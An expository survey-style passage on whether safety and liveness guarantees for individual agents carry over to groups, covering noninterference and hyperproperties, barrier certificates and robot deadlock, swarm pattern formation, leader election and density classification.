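| 3 | one, to A | even | odd |
| 4 | one, to A | odd | even |

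If the announcements differ, an observer knows that someone outside has entered at least one secret message. Each system is still running the program that made it secure on its own. When A was alone, the messages it sent at random hid how many it had received. Once A is connected to B, those messages appear in both counts and cancel out when an observer compares them.

The leak in this example is very small, but Brackin and colleagues point out that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) calculates the size of the leak in a related example of McCullough's. If each of the two components processes its secret messages fast enough, a malicious program cannot use either one alone to signal to an outsider, but the program can transmit about 0.17 bits per symbol when the components are connected.

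### Why the argument from the first offender does not apply

The earlier proof about c and d relied on finding the moment when someone first broke a promise. A leak of this kind has no such moment, because a single run can't show whether a system is secure. "Odd, even" is a leak only because the system could not have produced it without a secret input.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, make this precise. Let T be the set of all executions a system can produce. An ordinary property P, in Alpern and Schneider's sense, is a set of acceptable executions, and the system has it if T ⊆ P, meaning that each of its executions is acceptable by itself. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable *systems*, and the system has it if T ∈ H. One version of the secrecy requirement, *generalized noninterference*, is a hyperproperty:

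for all t₁, t₂ in T there is a t₃ in T with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂.

In other words, anything the public sees must be compatible with any secrets people might have entered. The connected pair fails this test. If t₁ is a run with one secret input from outside, and t₂ is a run with no such input where both systems announce "odd", then t₃ would need one secret outside input and two matching announcements, which is impossible.

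Hyperproperties can concern performance as well as secrecy. A limit on the mean response time over all of a system's executions is a hyperproperty, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

Removing some of a program's executions preserves an ordinary property, because the remaining executions are still acceptable, but it may violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 cannot tell whether it is the secret bit. If a programmer removes the first two options, every remaining run was possible before, but the program now always prints the secret.

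Connecting systems also removes executions, because the messages one system sends have to match those the other receives. McLean uses this to explain why secrecy may not survive. The requirement is that a third execution exist for every pair, and the connection may have removed that third execution. How many executions are removed depends on how the systems are connected. McLean proved that generalized noninterference survives if two systems that have it run side by side, or if one passes its output to the other and gets nothing back. It can fail when the second system also sends messages to the first, so McLean attributes the failure in McCullough's example to feedback. Agents that work together nearly always have feedback, because they respond to each other.

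Designers can avoid the problem by setting a stricter requirement for each part. Roughly, a system meets McCullough's *restrictiveness* requirement if a secret input never changes anything that affects later public behaviour. System B fails it because a secret message followed by "stop" can lead to a different announcement than "stop" alone. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting any two restrictive systems produces another restrictive system, even with feedback.

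McLean's *separability* is simpler and also still holds under feedback. It requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public history, as if two unconnected machines were handling them. This requirement is severe, and *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls it unrealistic in practice. The zone rule was similarly restrictive, since it guaranteed that robots would not collide by keeping them apart.

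### The conditions for carry-over

A guarantee about the members carries over to the group if the following conditions hold:

1. The individual constraints together entail the group's requirement in every environment that the guarantee is meant to cover.
2. Each agent keeps its constraint whenever its stated assumptions are true, and the other agents' constraints and known facts about the environment make them true.
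3. Promises that depend on each other in a circle are safety properties, and each lasts at least one step longer than the promises it relies on. Promises of progress rest on something that an agent will do unconditionally.
4. If the requirement compares different executions, as secrecy does, the members have a property that provably survives the way they are connected.

A group that fails to meet these conditions may still behave well. In *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, Maier proves that any circular rule of this kind that never certifies a bad system will be unable to certify some good ones. A failed proof is therefore a reason to look more closely at the group, but it does not show that the group is dangerous.

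### Unknown newcomers

All of these conditions concern the other agents or the environment, so relying on them requires knowledge that in many applications nobody has. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) defines an *open system* as one that interacts with an environment that neither it nor its builder controls. It adds that no system will behave as intended if its environment is hostile enough. If a visiting contractor drives an extra robot across the warehouse floor, it may hit a robot that has never left its zone. The original robots have all kept their constraints, and the proof that they cannot collide with each other is still correct, but it doesn't cover the contractor's robot.

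This is a serious objection to relying on composition in public places or on the internet, though a conditional guarantee is still of some use there. Under Abadi and Lamport's version of a contract, an agent has to keep its promise until after its surroundings have broken the assumption, so one can tell from a record of events who failed first. The owner of a system can also restrict what newcomers can do. Brackin and colleagues show that an untrusted program cannot spoil the secrecy of an otherwise restrictive system if it can receive only messages at or below its own security level and send only messages at or above it. Nobody has to inspect the program, which may even be malicious. But someone has to control every channel it could use, and the result covers only secrecy, so the program could still send nonsense or refuse to work.

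Contracts are hard to establish for language-model agents, even when the group's members are known. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying such agents, found no general framework for proving properties of arbitrary groups from their parts. It lists contracts for agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses a program to monitor an agent's tool calls during a run. The monitor can detect a refund above the limit as soon as the agent issues it. But if the contract says that every request will eventually receive a response, the monitor can't determine whether the agent has met it while the run continues.

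*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizational boundaries, recommends testing all the agents together in the configuration in which they will be deployed. This is sensible for a fixed team, but an open system has no final configuration to test.

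## Collision avoidance that is proven safe and can still get stuck

Fixed zones on a warehouse floor prevent collisions but confine each robot to its zone. *Barrier certificates* are less restrictive. They limit how fast a robot may approach its neighbours, with tighter limits at shorter distances. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, proved that robots never collide if each keeps to its own limits, and tested the method on real robots. This is one of the clearest successes of individual constraints, because each robot can comply using only what it senses nearby. But robots that comply perfectly can still come to a standstill and never reach their goals.

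### A speed limit that depends on distance

The mathematics is simplest for robots that can change their velocity instantly. Let p₁ and p₂ be the positions of two robots, v₁ and v₂ their velocities, and D the smallest acceptable distance between their centres. Define

h = |p₁ − p₂|² − D²

This number is positive while the robots are further apart than D, and zero when they are exactly D apart. To keep it from becoming negative, the certificate limits how fast it may fall:

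dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how late the robots may slow down. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of decrease, and at h = 0 it may not decrease at all. Working out the derivative gives

2(p₁ − p₂)·(v₁ − v₂) ≥ −γh

This condition involves both velocities, so it isn't yet a constraint on either robot. Splitting the burden equally produces one constraint for each:

Robot 1: 2(p₁ − p₂)·v₁ ≥ −γh/2

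Robot 2: 2(p₂ − p₁)·v₂ ≥ −γh/2

Adding the two halves gives the joint condition. Each half contains only one robot's velocity, so a robot that can measure the distance and direction to its neighbour can satisfy its half without knowing what the neighbour is about to do.

Now suppose the robots drive straight at each other, a distance d apart. Each half then limits one robot's speed to γh/(4d). If D is 1 m, γ is 1 per second and the robots start 2 m apart, then h = 4 − 1 = 3, and each robot may approach at no more than 3/8 = 0.375 m/s. Suppose also that both would drive at 1 m/s if nothing were in the way, so each always goes as fast as its limit permits.

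| Time (s) | Distance between centres (m) | Speed limit for each robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1.450 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 1.186 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 1.010 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.0001 | 0.00003 |

If both robots comply, they never get closer than 1 m, because h cannot fall faster than it would under dh/dt = −γh. This means h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which is always positive. The argument holds whatever the robots' goals and paths are, and it extends to larger groups, with one pair of halves for each pair of robots. In this simple version a robot can always comply, because standing still satisfies all of its halves. Premise 3 of the argument from individual constraints is therefore a theorem for the requirement "no collisions".

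The theorem holds only if every robot complies. Suppose robot 2 ignores its half of the constraint and keeps driving at 1 m/s. In less than a second, the distance between the robots' centres falls to 1 m, where robot 1 must stop approaching but may stand still. Below 1 m, h is negative and robot 1 must back away, but only slowly. When the centres are half a metre apart, robot 1 must retreat at only 0.375 m/s while robot 2 advances at 1 m/s. If the robots are half a metre wide, they collide at that point, even though robot 1 has met its half of the constraint throughout.

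Robot 1 could protect itself by taking full responsibility for avoiding the collision. At a distance of 2 m, it would immediately have to back away at 0.25 m/s. Wang and colleagues treat moving obstacles this way, as robots that do nothing to avoid a collision. But robot 1 would need to know that robot 2 is not cooperating, and it would need free space behind it.

The equal split also restricts robots more than the joint condition requires. If robot 2 is parked, robot 1 could approach at 0.75 m/s without violating the joint condition, but its half limits it to 0.375 m/s. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in simulations in which 20 robots on a circle swapped places with those opposite. The robots slowed down earlier and took longer when the condition was split among them than under a central controller.

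### Robots with momentum

Real robots cannot stop instantly, so Wang and colleagues control acceleration instead of velocity. Let αᵢ be the greatest acceleration or braking that robot i can manage, Δp the difference between the two positions and Δv the difference between the two velocities. They use

h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(|Δp| − D)) + Δp·Δv/|Δp|

The square root is the highest closing speed at which the two robots, both braking as hard as they can, could still avoid coming closer than D. The other term is the current closing speed with a minus sign. If both robots can brake at 1 m/s² and are 2 m apart with D = 1 m, the square root is 2 m/s. If each robot is moving at 1 m/s towards the other, each needs half a metre to stop, so together they use the whole metre available.

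The certificate again limits how fast h may fall, this time to γh³. The robots divide the avoidance in proportion to their braking power, so more agile robots do more of it. Each robot has a *nominal controller*, a program that steers it towards its goal as if no collision could happen. Many times a second, the robot calculates the permitted acceleration closest to the one its nominal controller outputs. If the nominal acceleration is permitted, the robot uses it unchanged.

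Robots that are far enough apart can ignore each other because their speed limits prevent them from meeting soon, so the calculation stays small even in a large group. With 100 robots, a central computer took 238 milliseconds per update, while a single robot computing its own part took 8 milliseconds. In a physical experiment, eight small wheeled robots swapped positions in a confined space within 15 seconds without colliding, although their nominal controllers drove them straight at one another.

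Momentum does weaken the guarantee in one respect. A robot between several neighbours may have no available acceleration that satisfies all its constraints, and because it is already moving, it can no longer comply by standing still. Wang and colleagues add a stricter certificate for this case. Each robot always keeps enough distance to brake to a stop, and brakes whenever it has no other permitted option. This restores the proof but makes the robots more cautious. In a simulated encounter between two robots, the stricter certificate overrode the nominal controllers for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary one.

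A laboratory can also use certificates to protect its robots against other people's programs. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a collection of small robots that researchers elsewhere can control over the internet. Before a command reaches the motors, the laboratory checks it against a barrier certificate and changes it as little as possible to prevent collisions. Even a careless or faulty program cannot make the robots collide, because the laboratory controls this filter. This makes premise 2 much easier to defend than if each visitor had to promise to drive safely.

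### Standing still at the safety distance

After ten seconds, the two robots in the table are about a tenth of a millimetre from the safety distance and have practically stopped. Each robot's goal is still on the far side of the other robot. The constraint allows them to drive sideways, since it limits only the part of the velocity that points at the other robot. They don't swerve because each picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it would choose alone, which points straight ahead. When the limit on forward motion reaches zero, the closest permitted velocity is also zero.

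Wang and colleagues define a deadlock here as a state in which a robot is stationary, with a command of zero, although its nominal controller outputs a nonzero command. The certificate has worked as designed, since no robot has broken its constraint and none ever will. But if the group requirement is that both robots arrive without colliding, premise 3 is false.

*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes deadlock as a balance of forces. In the head-on case, the nominal controller pulls each robot forward at 1 m/s, and the constraint pushes back just as hard. Grover and colleagues proved that the set of deadlocked configurations is non-empty and bounded, and that it lies on the boundary of the safe region, where robots are as close as they are allowed to be. Their later paper, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot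 Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022), concludes that deadlock occurs to ensure safety when the robots are about to lose it. The standstill therefore results from the collision-avoidance method itself, at least while the robots choose their velocities in this way, and not from a programming mistake.

Deadlock need not be common, however. If the two robots stand 1 m apart on an open floor and one of them is a millimetre to the side, the line between them is slightly tilted. Stopping the motion along that line leaves each robot with a tiny sideways velocity, which widens their sideways offset. If both nominal controllers keep commanding 1 m/s straight ahead, the robots are side by side after about four seconds and can drive on. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Jankovic,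 Santillo and Wang that also classifies two-robot deadlock as an unstable equilibrium.

So in practice, sensor noise would soon free two robots that met in the middle of an empty hall. It would not free them in a doorway or a corridor too narrow for two, because the walls would keep them from moving sideways. Larger groups are harder to assess because the difficulty of Grover and colleagues' analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

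### The freezing robot

A robot can also get stuck among people who are moving without difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. When a crowd becomes dense enough, the robot's planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause found that a robot gets stuck in a dense crowd largely because it predicts each person's path separately, and so ignores that people make room for others, including robots. The accuracy and uncertainty of the individual predictions had little to do with it. If the robot allows for every place a person might be a few seconds later, those places soon cover the whole floor, but even a very precise forecast of people walking on regardless would leave it no gap.

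In the head-on example, a robot programmed to expect an oncoming pedestrian to keep walking at 1 m/s must do all the avoiding. With D = 1 m and γ = 1 per second, it may not advance towards anyone less than about 2.4 m away. A robot programmed to expect the pedestrian to do half the avoiding may keep advancing, more and more slowly, until they are 1 m apart. In a station where there is always someone within two metres in every direction, the first robot cannot advance in any direction.

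*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation, and develops a statistical model of how people and robots adjust their paths to each other. Relying on cooperation weakens the guarantee, because the robot is safe only if people also help avoid collisions. A designer can't program pedestrians to do that, and some may be looking at their phones. The agents in Adalat and colleagues' contracts also relied on their teammates, but those teammates ran software that the designer could check.

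### Ways out of a deadlock

Giving one robot three quarters of the burden instead of half would not keep the two from getting stuck. Each robot's limit is a fraction of γh, and h is zero at the safety distance, so both would still stop there. Getting past each other requires changing the directions in which they try to go, or having one go first.

Wang and colleagues use a rule resembling a traffic law. A robot can detect that it is deadlocked when it is stationary despite a command to move from its nominal controller. It then adds a small push to the left of its intended direction. If it is wedged between two neighbours, it loosens the constraint on its left and tightens the one on its right. When all the robots do this, they circle each other clockwise, and the certificate continues to prevent collisions.

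The rule works only if everyone uses the same side. The language-model drivers with American and Indian habits did not, and they blocked the emergency vehicle. The proof shows that the new command is not zero, so the robots start moving again, but it doesn't show that they ever arrive. It also doesn't apply to a robot that has no permitted movement. Robots that have escaped from a deadlock may end up in a *livelock*, in which they keep moving without ever finishing, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step aside in the same direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting robots move only in directions that reduce some measure of the remaining journey. That measure would then fall steadily, as a liveness proof typically requires.

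Random moves require no shared convention and would soon free two robots that meet face to face, as in the doorway. But Wang and colleagues point out that several robots moving at random may act against one another. Suppose eight robots meet in a ring and can get out only by all circulating in the same direction. If each chooses a direction by tossing a coin, they will all agree, on average, in one attempt out of 128.

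Robots could instead negotiate over who goes first. This takes time and a working radio link. They also need a way to break ties, such as serial numbers, because two identical robots running the same program on the same data will make the same offer. A brief exchange may not be enough either, as DPBench showed with language models in the dining philosophers problem.

A designer can also decide in advance which agent tends to give way. A controller that Rostomyan and colleagues published in November 2026 allows this for robots driving along straight corridors that cross. When it calculates each robot's acceleration, it uses a table of preferences, which has a pair of numbers for every two robots to set which of them should tend to yield. The order can still change, because these are only preferences. In one simulation, the robot that was due to go first broke down 10 m before the crossing,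 and the other went ahead.

Rostomyan and colleagues prove that their robots cannot all come to rest before one has passed the crossing. The proof assumes that each robot's own controller would accelerate from a standstill, and that one robot takes precedence over all the others. If all the robots were at rest, the safety constraint would not restrict acceleration at that instant, so the robot with precedence would start to move. Rostomyan and colleagues also prove that the group stays safe if the safety margin is large enough to absorb small violations of the constraint. In the simulations, the robots had a radius of 1 m, and the controller aimed to let only one at a time come closer to the crossing than 4 m plus a stopping distance.

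This is a stronger result than getting stationary robots to move again, because it rules out the standstill in advance. It still doesn't prove that every robot arrives. If the leading robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other waits safely at the edge but makes no progress. The simulations involved only two robots. The method also relies on a central computer that receives the state of every robot, so its guarantee doesn't yet extend to groups that have only local rules.

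Grover and colleagues derived a decentralized algorithm from the geometry of the deadlocked configurations and proved that it brings the robots to their goals without collisions. They simulated it with two and three robots and tested it on real ones. Other researchers are trying to keep such deadlocks from forming, for example by having each robot adjust its motion slightly in advance. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of navigation in places such as doorways and narrow passages, lists several recent papers on this, including one on a decentralized method called Merry-Go-Round.

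### A swarm that is proven to finish

A group can have proofs of both safety and liveness even if its members cannot talk, remember anything or tell each other apart. Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots*, designed such a swarm to arrange itself into a chosen shape. Coppola (2021), in *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms*, gives a revised version of the proof. (The earlier paper uses the word "deadlock" for what the later one calls livelock.)

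The robots live on an unlimited grid. Each knows which way is north and senses which of the eight squares around it are occupied, so it can have 2⁸ = 256 different views. It doesn't know where it is, how many robots there are or what the whole group looks like. A robot chooses its next step at random from a list of permitted moves, which depends only on its current view. The designer draws up the list in three steps:

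1. Remove every move into an occupied square.
2. Remove every move after which the robot and its former neighbours would no longer form one connected group.
3. Remove all moves from any view that occurs in the desired shape, so that a robot with such a view stays where it is.

In a small triangle of four robots, three stand in a row and the fourth is above the middle one. The left robot has neighbours to the east and north-east, and the right robot has neighbours to the west and north-west. The top robot has neighbours to the south-west, south and south-east, and the middle robot has them to the west, north and east. A robot with any of these four views stays put, and a robot with any other view keeps moving if it can.

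The safety proof assumes that only one robot moves at a time. That robot can see the square it is about to enter, so it never hits another robot. After the move it is still connected to each of its former neighbours, either directly or through another of them, so the group has not split. Since every move avoids collisions and keeps the group connected, any sequence of moves does too.

Liveness is harder to guarantee, because the third step makes robots stop on purpose. A robot's view may match one from the triangle even when the group is far from forming a triangle. If every robot either has such a view or cannot move for other reasons, the group is deadlocked in the wrong shape. A livelock can also occur when one robot links two halves of a group. That robot can step back and forth between the halves but is not allowed to leave, because the group would split. If every other robot has a view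 that requires it to stay, the linking robot moves back and forth forever.

To rule out deadlock, a computer tries to fit the views together like pieces of a jigsaw. For the triangle, only the four views above need to be considered. Four robots can have them in 35 combinations, counting those in which several robots have the same view, and simple checks eliminate most of these. For instance, two left ends, one top and one right end cannot form a shape, because each left end must have a top robot to its north-east, and a top robot has room for only one neighbour to its south-west. If the views fit together only in the desired shape, the group cannot stop in any other.

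To exclude livelock, Coppola looks for robots that are free to travel. Such a robot has at least one permitted move, and its neighbours would remain connected to each other if it left. It can therefore walk around the outside of the group. The theorem says that the swarm eventually forms the desired shape, given that deadlock is impossible, if four conditions hold:

1. Starting from any view, a robot can come to have any view in the desired shape through its own moves and those of its neighbours.
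2. Every arrangement other than the desired one contains a free robot or eventually leads to one that does.
3. A free robot can reach all the open squares around its neighbours.
4. A robot that has been staying put can move again when another arrives next to it, unless it is nearly surrounded.

The free robot can then fill any gap on the outside of the group. If it stops before the shape is complete, another robot must be able to move, because deadlock is impossible. A free robot will then appear again. If the free robot is trapped inside a ring of others, the ring eventually collapses and releases a free robot on the outside. Each arrival also sets stationary robots moving, so the group cannot cycle through the same few arrangements forever. So from any starting arrangement, some sequence of permitted moves ends in the desired shape.

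Choosing moves at random makes this possibility a guarantee. A connected group of a given size has only finitely many shapes, and from each it has some chance of reaching the desired one within a limited number of moves, so the chance of never reaching it is zero. Like the guarantee for the coin-tossing robots in the doorway, this one is probabilistic and has no time limit.

The method's main attraction is that a computer can check the conditions against livelock by examining the 256 views and the changes between them, without listing the possible arrangements of the whole group. This keeps the work the same however many robots there are. Searching for wrong shapes takes more work as robots are added, but the jigsaw checks keep it manageable.

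Robots with barrier certificates, like pattern-forming robots, begin by removing unsafe options. A robot with a certificate then takes the remaining option closest to its nominal controller's command, and that option may be to stand still forever. A pattern-forming robot picks any remaining option, even one that leads away from the goal. Moving away from the goal is safe because the unsafe options have already been removed, and it lets the group get out of arrangements that would otherwise trap it.

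### Assumptions and costs

The proof assumes that the group starts connected, that it has exactly the number of robots the shape requires, and that all of them work. It also relies on the common north, without which many views become indistinguishable and the conditions may fail. Finally, it assumes that only one robot moves at a time, which is unrealistic for robots with separate clocks. Coppola and colleagues approximate this by having each robot wait while it senses a neighbour moving. In simulations with continuous motion and no shared clock, the robots still formed their shapes without colliding or splitting up, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

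The conditions are stricter than necessary. A slanted line fails them because the robot at each end has only one neighbour. The search also found a wrong shape, a kind of slanted H, in which the group could settle. In the simulations Coppola reports, the robots still formed the line.

Wandering is also extremely slow. In every run, 20 robots needed at least 250,000 moves to form a cross. This is an obstacle for flying robots, whose batteries last minutes. Coppola and colleagues therefore tried to speed up the process by permitting fewer moves. In one variation, robots with more than five neighbours stayed where they were, and the swarm formed its shapes sooner.

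A further restriction required every robot in the neighbourhood to keep at least one neighbour directly to the north, south, east or west after each move. Triangles of four and nine robots formed much faster in all 100 runs, although the restricted list of moves no longer met the conditions of the theorem. Six robots never formed a hexagon and kept rearranging themselves indefinitely. They did not collide, because every move left on the list was already safe, but the restriction had removed moves they needed to form the hexagon. The analysis of local views had predicted this failure before the simulation.

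## Group results that no rule based on local information can secure

A designer could repair the rule that kept six robots from forming a hexagon by restoring the missing moves. But for some group results, under any local rule the designer chooses, the group will fail in some situation even though every agent follows the rule. Premise 3 of the argument from individual constraints is therefore false for every rule the agents could have.

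Such theorems always depend on assumptions about what the agents can sense and remember, and whether they can make random choices. A small change in these assumptions may make the group result achievable, though often with a weaker guarantee.

### Identical agents cannot elect a leader

A group can settle many disputes by putting one agent in charge. In *leader election*, exactly one agent must become leader, and all the others must know that they are not. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors connected in a ring cannot do this with a deterministic program, one that makes no random choices. The lecture chapter *Leader Election* gives a short proof for processors that work in rounds. In each round, they send messages to their neighbours, read those they receive and update their own state.

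1. All the processors start in the same state, because they are identical and have no names.
2. Processors in the same state send the same messages, so each receives what every other receives. Since they all run the same program, they all move to the same new state.
3. Step 2 applies again in the next round, and in every round after that, so the processors are always in the same state as each other.
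4. If one processor declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round. The ring therefore has either no leader or as many leaders as processors.

The proof holds however much memory and computing power the processors have, even if each processor is given the total number of processors and the clockwise direction. It also covers processors without a common clock, because they might happen to run in step, and a guarantee has to hold in that case too.

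Two robots at a doorway face the same difficulty if they run the same program and each has the same view from its own side. No deterministic rule can then make just one of them give way. Copies of a language model are rarely so closely matched, because their output is usually partly random, but they can come close. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents building a game together gave their branches of the code the same name.

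### Serial numbers and coin tosses

The simplest solution is to give each processor a different number. Each processor sends its number clockwise around the ring and passes on only numbers larger than any it has seen. Only the largest number gets all the way round, and the processor that receives its own number back becomes the leader. If no message takes longer than one unit of time, a ring of n processors is certain to have a leader within 2n − 1 units.

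Electing the processor with the largest number as leader works only if the numbers are unique, which an inspector cannot check by looking at one processor. If two processors share the largest number, each receives the other's message, treats it as its own and becomes leader. Unique numbers may also be unavailable. In *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, Fokkink gives Lego Mindstorms chips as an example of machines without identities, and the FireWire bus as a case where transmitting identities may use too many resources.

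Processors without names can use random draws to choose a leader instead. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, give a method for a ring whose size *n* every processor knows. All *n* processors start out active. When the number of active processors is *a*, each of them becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Every candidate sends a token round the ring, which takes *n* steps, and every processor counts the tokens. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next draw. If there are none, the same processors draw again.

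With two processors, exactly one becomes a candidate half the time, so they need two draws on average. In large rings the average approaches 2.44 draws, or about 244 steps for 100 processors. The ring never has two leaders (the safety property), because a candidate becomes leader only after a complete count finds no other candidate. A leader eventually emerges with probability one (the liveness property), but there is no fixed time by which this must happen.

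Randomness is no longer enough if the processors have no idea of the ring's size. Suppose a program can elect a leader in a ring of three after some series of coin tosses. In a ring of six, both processors in each opposite pair may by chance get the same tosses as their counterpart in the ring of three. They then receive the same messages as that counterpart, so two processors become leaders. This is unlikely in any one ring of six, but longer rings have more places where it could happen. For the related task of working out the ring's size, Itai and Rodeh proved that, when messages can take any length of time, no program that always stops can keep its chance of being right above a fixed level in every ring. A rough estimate of the size is enough, since the processors can elect a leader by a similar method if they know a number N such that the ring has at least N but fewer than 2N members.

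### Finding the majority

Agents may also have to agree on a fact about the whole group. In the *density classification task*, cells are arranged in a ring, and each is in state 0 or 1. At every step, all cells update at once by the same rule, which uses only a cell's own state and the states of neighbours within a fixed distance. All cells must end in the state that most of them started in. The number of cells is odd to prevent ties, and one rule has to work for rings of every size.

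Finding the majority state is easy for anyone who can see the whole ring, but each cell sees only part of it and remembers only its current state. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no deterministic two-state rule always identifies the majority. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, by Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, gives a shorter proof that also covers rules with random choices.

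One local rule gives each cell the majority state among itself and its two immediate neighbours. On a ring of three cells in the states 110, it produces 111, which is correct because most of the cells began as 1. A larger ring made of ten copies of 110 followed by eleven 0s has twenty 1s and twenty-one 0s, so the correct result is all 0s. But most cells in the copied stretch have the same neighbouring states as in the small ring, so the rule again changes the 0s between 1s to 1s. After one step, 29 of the 41 cells are 1.

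A perfect rule would now have to turn all the cells to 1, because it must do that for any ring that starts with 29 ones out of 41, and the cells keep no record of the earlier count. But 0 had the majority at the start. (The majority-of-three rule itself gets stuck here with a block of 1s and a block of 0s, which is also a failure.)

Bušić and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that no rule can be perfect if it can change the number of 1s on a ring that is large compared with the rule's neighbourhood. If the rule adds 1s, enough copies can overturn a narrow majority of 0s, and if it removes them, the reverse happens. A perfect rule could therefore never change the number of 1s, so it could never turn a mixed ring into a uniform one, as the task requires. Random rules cannot be perfect either, because if the change happens with some probability, so does the wrong answer.

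Imperfect rules can still do fairly well. In the best-known one, published by Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin in 1978, each cell takes the majority of itself and two cells on one side, looking left if it is 0 and right if it is 1. According to *Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster* (2019), this rule gives the right answer for 81.5% of random starts on 149 cells. A cell that looks three cells each way can see 128 different patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules of this kind, which researchers have searched mainly by simulated evolution. The best one known to Stone and Bull (2009), in *Solving the Density Classification Task Using Cellular Automaton 184 with Memory*, scored 86%. *Efficient Solutions of the Density Classification Task in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (Laboudi, 2020) reports rules that look four cells each way, some of which may do better.

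These scores depend heavily on the choice of starts. When each of 149 cells is set at random, the majority typically leads by only about ten cells. Redeker (2014), in *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules*, credits the 1978 rule with success on 97% of densities on the same ring, a measure that gives lopsided starts much more weight. However, Fatès, Marcovici and Taati (2016), in *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem*, cite a proof that every two-state rule gets wrong some starts in which nearly all the cells agree. A high average score is therefore a poor guide to what a rule will do with a particular arrangement of cells.

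### Ways round the majority theorem

An exact method exists if the cells can switch from one rule to another at a set time. Fukś (2015), in *Solving two-dimensional density classification problem with two probabilistic cellular automata*, recalls this earlier discovery. The cells begin with the *traffic rule*, which treats each 1 as a car and each 0 as an empty space. A car moves one place to the right if that place is empty and otherwise waits. This spreads the cars out without changing their number. The cells then switch to majority-of-three. With seven cells, three of them 1, the ring develops like this:

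| Step | Rule | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1110000 |
| 1 | traffic | 1101000 |
| 2 | traffic | 1010100 |
| 3 | majority | 0101000 |
| 4 | majority | 0010000 |
| 5 | majority | 0000000 |

After step 2 no two 1s are adjacent, but some 0s still are, so the majority-of-three rule gradually turns all the 1s into 0s. Fukś proved that the cells always reach the right answer if they apply the traffic rule for (n − 2)/2 steps and then the majority rule for (n − 1)/2 steps, both rounded down. A ring of 149 cells finishes in 147 steps.

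The outcome is guaranteed within a fixed number of steps, but every cell has to know the length of the ring and count the steps. If the seven cells switch one step too early, majority-of-three turns 1101000 back into 1110000, and the ring stays in that state permanently.

The rule in Fatès (2011), *Stochastic Cellular Automata Solve the Density Classification Problem with an Arbitrary Precision*, needs no clock. At every step, each cell uses the majority rule with a small probability ε and the traffic rule otherwise, so the cars usually have time to spread out before the majority rule has much effect. For a ring of a given size, a designer can reduce the chance of error below any chosen level, though never to zero, by making ε smaller, but the cells then take longer to agree. Redeker suspects that no single value of ε achieves a given accuracy in rings of every size, though nobody had proved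 this when he wrote.

This guarantee differs from that of Itai and Rodeh's election, though both are probabilistic. Fatès's cells eventually agree, with probability one, but may agree on the wrong answer, whereas Itai and Rodeh's processors may take a long time but never choose wrongly. The election's kind of guarantee is much better for a group about to do something irreversible, because a delay leaves time to intervene.

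Memory can also help, but how much it helps depends on how it is used. Stone and Bull had each cell keep a running average of its past states, which its neighbours could read instead of its current state. Without memory, no rule that looks only at immediate neighbours did much better than 50% on 149 cells. With memory, the traffic rule reached 82% when it had up to 900 steps.

In *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet*, Perrotin, Balbi and Ruivo (2024) gave a method that always finds the majority symbol, whatever the size of the ring. Cells update one after another and can temporarily hold any of 16 extra symbols. In effect, each lap of the ring crosses out one 0 and one 1. When a lap finds only one kind left, that kind had the majority, and the method writes it into every cell. They proved the method correct and ran it on every starting configuration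 of up to 30 cells. But one cell has to update first, and identical cells cannot choose that cell by themselves without electing a leader.

Redeker also describes an easier version of the task, in which the cells need not all agree. The final ring must alternate between 0 and 1 except for blocks of the majority state. The traffic rule always achieves this, as in step 2 of the example, where the only equal neighbours are 0s. An observer can identify the majority from such a pair, but the states around a cell in the alternating part do not reveal it. Another relaxation allows extra states and excludes close votes. For any margin above zero, some rule with extra states is always right when the majority exceeds that margin.

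### Robots that cannot agree where to meet

In the *gathering problem*, mobile robots must meet at a single point that has not been chosen in advance. Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, describe the standard model, which Suzuki and Yamashita introduced. Each robot repeatedly observes the others, computes a destination and moves there. It uses its own frame of reference, whose directions and scale may change from one observation to the next. In the version used here, time runs in rounds, and any one or more of the robots may act in a given round. Suzuki and Yamashita proved that, under these conditions, no deterministic program can guarantee that two identical robots without memory will meet.

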